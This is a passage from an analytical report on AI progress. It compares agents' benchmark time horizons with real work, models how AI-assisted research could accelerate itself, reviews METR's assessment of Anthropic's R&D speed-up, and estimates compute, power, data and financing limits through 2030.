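The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences in the work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than ordinary jobs. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Launching a training run, one of the things OpenAI's agents do badly, is harder in both ways because a wrong setting can waste a lot of computing time.

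Agents have also completed much longer projects outside benchmarks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents at AI companies finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check, namely rewriting existing software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. The agents were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement. A single time horizon for "real work" averages over both kinds of work, as METR's horizon averages over its own tasks.

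Agents with a 16-minute horizon can still be useful on longer tasks. Under the earlier formula, an agent with a 46% success rate saves time on a three-hour task as long as asking and checking takes less than 83 minutes. In March, when the success rate was 23%, the limit was 41 minutes. In OpenAI's survey of its staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its members, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. Given the results of METR's first trial, though, such answers are better evidence of how people feel about the tools than of how much time the tools save.

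### A gap in level or in pace

When extending a trend, whether the gap between test scores and real work is growing matters more than its size at any one time. If AI is 33 times behind on real work but improves there at the same pace as on tests, it is about five doublings behind, which is a year and a half at METR's recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If it improves more slowly on real work, the delay keeps getting longer.

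Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Google has published results for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

OpenAI's two published length bands allow a rough check. The logistic curve that METR uses has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, and two success rates are enough to find both. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale gives lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds of success were 0.85 at the shorter length and 0.54 at the longer one, so a doubling of length divided the odds by 1.58. The slope b is then:

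b = ln 1.58 / ln 2 ≈ 0.66

This gives a 50% horizon of:

h = 2.83 hours × 0.85^(1 / 0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

The same calculation for March gives a slope of 1.0 and a much shorter horizon.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The same data therefore show fast growth in the 50% horizon and slow growth in the 80% horizon. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter, which held back the 80% horizon. At 50% success, the doubling time is longer than METR's recent 3.6 months but shorter than the seven months in its first paper. The gap would still widen by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

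The slow growth at 80% is much less certain. Both length bands are far above 16 minutes, so the calculation extends the curve far beyond the data. If agents had completed 14% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks in March instead of 13%, the doubling time for the 80% horizon would fall from 18 months to 8, but the doubling time for the 50% horizon would hardly change. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would give a firmer answer, but Naam's comparison would still cover only four months. At the pace METR has recently measured, a horizon would have slightly more than doubled in that time, and a modest change in what researchers delegated could hide much of that growth.

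There is strong evidence for a gap in level, though it is probably much smaller than 33-fold once the hours are comparable. The evidence for a gap in pace is weaker and depends heavily on how much reliability is required. A company that wants agents to work without supervision should care more about the 80% figure, and Naam's caution is justified for that figure.

Others, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect AI's performance at real work to catch up suddenly with its test scores. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one solved a famous open problem in mathematics. He thinks AI research is similar, because much of it involves working very persistently on problems that nobody has had time for. The comparison is strongest for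 experiments with a clear measure of success and weaker for deciding which experiments to run, since a researcher may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR tried to measure some of this harder work in its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models judged the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

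Accounts of the first task seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The rating and the finding on usefulness can both be true if the rating describes a design's general quality and "useful" means that METR would actually run it. An organization that already has a list of good ideas may have no use for one that is only acceptable. A yes-or-no count of useful designs would also stay at zero while the designs improved from hopeless to nearly good enough.

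On this reading, models improved considerably in a year at a task that is hard to check, but had not yet produced anything METR wanted. The ratings have no unit, so they can't show whether this improvement kept up with the improvement in coding. They also depend on the opinions of a few people at one organization. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

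The philosophical arguments test a skill related to AI research, though they are an odd choice for a study of it. Researchers have to notice where the reasoning fails in a plausible explanation of an experiment, and they usually can't run a program to find out. Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

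### More code and slightly more software

If agents made developers much more productive, the developers' output should have grown. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests. The data come from ordinary work rather than a benchmark.

However, a pull request is only a proposal that somebody has to review. Suppose a team used to receive 100 a month and accept 80. If it now receives 209 and accepts half, it accepts about 105, a gain of 31%, but its reviewers have more than twice as much to read. These acceptance rates are invented, but the maintainers' verdicts on test-passing repairs suggest the problem is real. Developers may also split the same work into smaller pieces when an agent makes each one easy to submit.

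Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect on published software as well as on coding. They found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. If a share s of the work is coding and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, total output grows by a factor of:

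1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8)

If coding was originally about 36% of the work, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users took as long as before, a 180% increase in code would raise releases by about 30%, roughly the observed increase. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The calculation assumes that each release contains as much code as before, which may be wrong, since agents tend to make long programs easy to write. It would also stop applying once agents took over a large part of the remaining work.

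Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sees a similar pattern in companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. He writes that they release software moderately faster, but that it is still unclear whether their users are better off, and that concerns are growing about code quality, maintenance and burnout. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, because nobody can specify it clearly enough to hand to AI.

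The download figures are consistent with his doubts but don't prove them right. Many of the extra releases may be small programs meant for a handful of users, and these can be useful even if few others download them. Improvements to existing software may also save users time without attracting new ones.

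## 2026: AI speeding up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use their own coding agents to develop new models. If the agents speed up that work, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up again. This feedback loop could keep progress going even if budgets stopped growing, so whether the trend continues depends partly on how strong the loop is. People often call the loop recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

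### A model of the loop

A simple model describes how algorithmic efficiency grows over time. More research effort speeds it up. Past progress slows it down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

A is efficiency, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much adding effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

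When AI does some of the research, effort depends on efficiency too, because better methods let a developer run more capable AI researchers, or more of them, on the same chips:

E = N × A^φ

N stands for the staff and chips that the company adds from outside the loop, and φ for how much AI contributes. Combining the two formulas gives:

growth rate of A = k × N^λ × A^(λφ − β)

If N stays fixed, progress accelerates only when λφ is greater than β, meaning that each improvement speeds up research more than it slows it down by making the next improvement harder.

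Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and each later doubling requires twice as much effort as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, depending on how much AI adds to research effort along the way.

| Growth in effort with each doubling of efficiency | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1.4 times | 12 | 17 | 24 | 35 |
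| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

With a 1.4-fold increase, AI makes the fourth doubling almost three times as fast as it would otherwise be, but progress still slows down. Progress accelerates by itself only if the increase is more than twofold.

Real companies keep adding staff and chips, so N grows too. If it grows at a steady rate and λφ is less than β, progress settles at a steady pace that is faster than it would be without the loop by a factor of:

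1 / (1 − p), where p = λφ / β

The number p is the share of any gain that comes back as a further gain. If p is 0.4, a 1% gain leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.67%. If p is above 1, each further gain is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and calls the quantity a "recursive reproduction number", after the number that determines whether an epidemic spreads. In this model, AI development could pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid when the threshold hasn't been passed. Other developments can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, for example, linked the 2024 speed-up mainly to the arrival of reasoning models.

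### The limit set by experiments

To find out whether a training method works, researchers usually have to train models with it, which takes compute. If AI multiplies research labour (L) but the compute for experiments (C) stays the same, the effect on research depends on how well labour can replace compute. Both L and C start at 1.

| How labour and compute combine | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
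|---|---|---|
| More labour can make up for scarce compute: √(L × C) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Research needs both: 2 / (1/L + 1/C) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If the second formula is more accurate, no amount of AI labour can more than double the research effort. φ would shrink as AI labour became plentiful, and an acceleration could begin and then fade.

Companies can ease the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and by using more efficient methods that let the same chips run more experiments. But small experiments are not always a good substitute for large ones, because some improvements help much more at larger scale, as the comparison of transformers with older designs suggested.

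Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, made a broader argument about bottlenecks in *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Patel. He thinks "intelligence explosion" is about as useful a term as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution, when farming, transport, law and finance all changed together. His argument is stronger for economic growth, which needs many industries to change, than for research inside one company that can buy most of what it lacks.

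### An estimate from before the autumn

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a series of more detailed models with several loops. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows how much of a gain returns, as p does in the simple model. They roughly calculated that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

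The paper also separates narrow ability from broad ability, since AI could become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. METR, where Cunningham works, introduced the paper in July, three weeks before METR staff began examining Anthropic's internal data, so the calculation doesn't include what they found.

### What AI companies count

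Most figures that companies publish about their use of AI describe how much work it does. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports a 45-fold increase over 2024 for the average engineer in the third quarter, and says Claude wrote 90% of contributions in September. The baselines differ slightly, but Anthropic's research almost certainly did not become five times as fast in three months, so code volume is a poor measure of progress.

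Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the amount of code is still somewhat informative. He argues that, under standard economic models, eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than doubled the average researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree.

The effect of faster coding on research output depends on whether extra code can replace other work. Suppose coding was a third of a researcher's job. If everything else takes as long as before, coding eight times faster raises output by a factor of 1 / (2/3 + 1/24), or about 1.4. If researchers can use extra code to avoid some of the other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of carefully choosing one, the factor might be closer to 8^(1/3), or 2.

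Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from end to end under human supervision. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so their errors could affect the result.

Even if the index is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

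OpenAI has reported its agents' success rates on research tasks, and Alphabet reports that AI generates half of Google's new code. Neither figure measures how much faster the companies' models are improving, so they can't be compared with the estimates for Anthropic. OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

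### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could speed up substantially before AI could do all the research by itself.

METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October, and published their findings on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length on his blog thezvi, they had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment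 for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Since October 2025, the AECI of Anthropic's models has grown by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

Drawing also on the interviews and other internal data, METR judges overall that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project thought it was about 2, but not all the researchers agreed, according to the opening of the report, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

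METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. One public piece of evidence is that the scores began rising faster around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff also told METR that AI had sped up work in their areas a lot, mostly by assisting people. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez quotes one researcher who credits promising discoveries to giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which work.

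Staff estimates of their own productivity gains were much higher than a factor of 2. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

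Such answers can also exaggerate the value of the extra work. In an earlier survey of AI use, METR (2026) noted that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't important enough to do before. For example, a researcher who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take has not necessarily learned twenty times as much.

METR looked for limits that might stop further progress within 12 months, including shortages of data, ideas, and compute for training or experiments. It found no significant limits, but its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion. The public version leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks, and this omission is especially important for experiment compute.

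### From 1.9 times to the effect of AI

A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its effect alone was:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

So AI would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Multiplying the parts of the speed-up instead of adding them gives nearly the same result, 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Uncertainty in the inputs matters far more. With the same 80% share, the result is 1.24 if the overall speed-up is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

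The effect on research itself was probably larger than 1.7. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that growth in compute and better methods had each supplied about half of the industry's earlier progress. If this was also true of Anthropic, and the compute half did not speed up, AI's whole contribution had to come through the other half:

1 + 0.72 / 0.5 ≈ 2.4

AI would then be making efficiency grow about 2.4 times as fast. In the simple model, setting 1 / (1 − p) equal to 2.4 gives a p of about 0.6. Even METR's high value of 3 for the overall speed-up gives a p of less than 0.8. The pace can therefore double even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' judgement.

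But this calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. If the pace is still rising, today's speed-up could be an early stage of a loop with p above 1. METR mentions signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen again recently. Seeing whether the pace levels off over the next year will be more informative than a second estimate of the current speed, provided staff and chips don't grow unusually fast.

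### One jump or a steeper line

Toby Ord thinks the published scores support a smaller speed-up. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than its Opus models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for that jump.

The old pace was 15 points a year, so progress at 1.9 times that pace would add 7 or 8 more points in a year than progress at 1.4 times. A jump of roughly that size is plausible. Anthropic measured its first Mythos model at 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but it measured the later Opus 4.7 at only 1 point above.

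The models since then are harder to explain with a jump alone. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one fits the scores well. Without the Mythos models, the newer line is steeper still, at almost 35 points a year. That pace can't last, since the Opus models would soon overtake Mythos, and Anthropic may have produced some of the gain by training smaller models on Mythos's answers. The user guesses that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

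METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and almost every version gave about 2. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair reply to the claim that Ord's calculation disproves METR's judgement, but outsiders can't test the stronger evidence. From the scores alone, a figure between 1.4 and 1.9 is easy to defend.

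### Catching up and a slow start

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. The record on the public index was still rising by about 15 points a year in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, its current pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

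METR offers another explanation, that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

Catching up should also get harder once a company reaches the front, as Anthropic did in June with Claude Fable 5. METR's newest data come from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Including them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report. Catching up may therefore explain part of the rise in late 2025 and early 2026, but it is a weaker explanation for the months after June.

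### More people and more money

Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and the company has signed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Growth in spending doesn't explain an acceleration by itself, because Anthropic was already adding staff and chips during the slower period. Spending on one of them would have to have grown faster than before. METR ruled this out for training compute, but faster hiring is harder to rule out. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the report, two mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher prefers a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

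Spending on agents is harder to classify, because it is part of AI's contribution but the company has to pay for it. A chart that dprkay examined shows that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of token use doubled their daily use between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 worth of tokens each. Four more doublings would bring that to $120,000 a day. The true cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of these amounts, but a speed-up that relies on each researcher using ever more tokens will still soon be limited by the budget. In the simple model, this spending belongs partly in N, so p may be lower than the 0.6 calculated above.

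### Checkable tasks and hidden evidence

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to grade. The index may therefore overstate improvement in the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues separated narrow from broad ability with this possibility in mind.

The index can also miss progress. METR points out that Claude's mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

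The strength of the feedback loop depends largely on how much of AI research resembles what the index measures. Deciding which large experiments to run does not, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. If those decisions come to take up most of researchers' time, faster progress on checkable work will speed up research less and less.

The redactions make these disputes hard to settle. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the evidence.

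Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

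METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Anthropic has a reason to report less acceleration, because its safety policy calls for stronger precautions if AI speeds up its research enough. But it is also about to sell shares, and might like investors to think that it is speeding up.

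### Anthropic's changing estimates

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that August report said AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet doubling its pace. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private numbers, which is closer to 2 than most readers of the public report would have guessed.

Anthropic has since given several more estimates, some of them in system cards, the documents that it publishes with new models.

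| Document, 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2x |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9x on AECI, about 2x overall |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Threshold of 2x not met by this model, though "uncertain" |
| Anthropic's share prospectus, 10 November | Threshold met |

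The August report compares research with and without AI, while METR compares two periods, and Anthropic's staff were already using some AI in the earlier one. The figures also cover different models. For both reasons, the table doesn't show that the speed-up itself rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in two months.

The last two documents seem to contradict each other because they differ in scope. The system card covers one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the decision in the prospectus rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and on what the company expects from future models. Anthropic's policy allows this because it applies when staff observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

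Deciding on expectations is useful in practice because a significant acceleration can go undetected until after it happens. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* that Anthropic admitted to having missed one in this way in the past, in a version of the prospectus filed on 2 November. The index can show a change of slope only after several new models have come out, and by then Anthropic is already using them to build the next ones.

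## 2026 to 2030: compute, power, data and money

However much AI speeds up research, new models still need chips, electricity, training data and money. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, estimates the largest training run that each physical input would allow by 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and GPT-4's training had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations.

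| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread over many US sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time that data takes to pass through a model's layers, which run one after another. Developers can process more text in parallel, but the benefit eventually shrinks, so a training run of fixed length has a maximum size. That maximum is too large to constrain training this decade.

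Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips, and did not analyse in depth whether anyone would pay for such a run.

So far, training compute has kept pace with the forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in spring 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2029. But this comparison relies on one model, because leading developers have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

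### Chips and data centres

Data centres are easier to track, since satellites can photograph them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

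An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If a developer used all of Colossus 2 for nine months and got 40% of the theoretical speed, the run would come to:

(1.1 × 10^6) × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (2.3 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^28 operations

That is a tenth of the training run Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. Plans for the next sites suggest slower growth, with the largest site's capacity doubling about every ten months and reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. Even at that pace, one site could support the full run by the middle of 2029. But plans often slip, and a company would have to stop using the site for everything else.

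The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the record sites. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. The 2024 analysis had already identified packaging and memory as the main constraints on chip production.

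Leading developers have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

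The two companies' compute can't keep growing this fast. If they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and those growth rates hold, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach 80% in three years, around the end of 2028. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry's.

### Power

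The 2024 analysis worked out the electricity for a run of 2 × 10^29 operations from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The new run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2, and longer training by 3:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

In spring 2026, the largest known AI data center had about 1.1 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has been doubling every ten months. If that continues, a 6-gigawatt site would open in 2028.

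Electricity networks can't easily keep up with that pace. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. But the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years. A 10-gigawatt site would need about as much power as Epoch AI expected all data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest American cluster, to have in 2030.

Companies can generate power on site or spread a training run across several locations, though other customers may object. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the purchase to 300, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of the grid's costs.

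For now the shortage is causing delays. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its spending still rose steeply that year. Power hasn't stopped growth yet, though it was a good guess for the first physical limit.

### Data

Training text has to grow along with compute, but more slowly. Chinchilla used 20 tokens of text per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula C = 6ND gives:

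C = 0.3 × D²

A run with four times the compute therefore needs only twice the text.

| Training run | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4's total, if all of it were pretraining) | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 400 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion |
| 10^32 | 20 quadrillion |

The indexed web has about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected that to grow by half by 2030. Much of it is low quality or unavailable. Images, audio and video might triple the total. Given these uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated a 2030 supply of between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would use up the low estimate in late 2028 and might not use up the high one until well into the 2030s.

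Developers can also get by with less new text. They can train on the same text several times, although each pass teaches the model less. Epoch AI's range already includes this repetition. Developers can also have models write synthetic data, which helps most when a program or a stronger model can remove the mistakes.

RL depends much less on human text, because the model writes its own attempts. DeepSeek needed only about 200,000 problems. Developers instead need RL environments, which are tasks with tools and a reliable way to score the result. These are much easier to make for programming than for fields like management. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in coding and mathematics before 2030, but it could hold back fields where nobody can write a good scoring rule.

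### Money

Spending has grown so quickly that money may become the limit before electricity or text does. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had over $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of their total for all of 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | About $250 billion | About $425 billion | $720–740 billion planned |
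| Growth in revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google | 3.2x | 4.7x | 8x a year, in the first months |

The 2025 spending figure is calculated from the 70% growth that Epoch AI reports for that year. The revenue growth figure comes from Todd. Revenue started much lower than spending. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, while OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February.

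Epoch AI estimates that all AI capital spending, not just that of these four companies, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Suppose it keeps growing 70% a year while world output grows 5% in money terms. After n years its share would be:

1% × (1.70 / 1.05)^n

It reaches 5% after ln 5 / ln 1.62 = 3.3 years, around the start of 2030. The other column assumes that spending doubles each year. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share, fourfold growth in their compute would require even more than that.

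| Share of world output | Years, if spending grows 70% a year | Years, if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Nobody knows what share investors would accept, but raising the ceiling from 5% to 10% would let spending keep growing at its recent rate for only about one more year. That growth could continue for two or three years, and perhaps five, but not for ten unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

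Some of the strain is already visible. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares then had a record fall, losing nearly $500 billion in market value. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and that Meta is considering $95 billion.

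Spending is still likely to rise. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Even that would be growth of about 60%, somewhat below the recent pace.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders can fill the gap for now. Its example is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion to firms building five data centres.

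Most of that money came with a guarantee. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google backs the rent on the data centres. Most of the guaranteed chip debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion of chip debt without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also the last to be repaid.

The case shows that a young company can borrow far more than it earns if a richer one backs it. We can't tell from it how many times Google and Broadcom can do this, and Epoch AI published it in August, before share prices fell in October. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive puts the figure at up to $50 billion. At the higher figure, meeting the demand McKinsey projects for 2030 could cost close to $7 trillion, according to The Information, which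 calls capital rather than compute the main bottleneck. That claim seems premature for 2026, when chips and finished sites were also scarce, but it could well be true by 2029.

### The cost of running models

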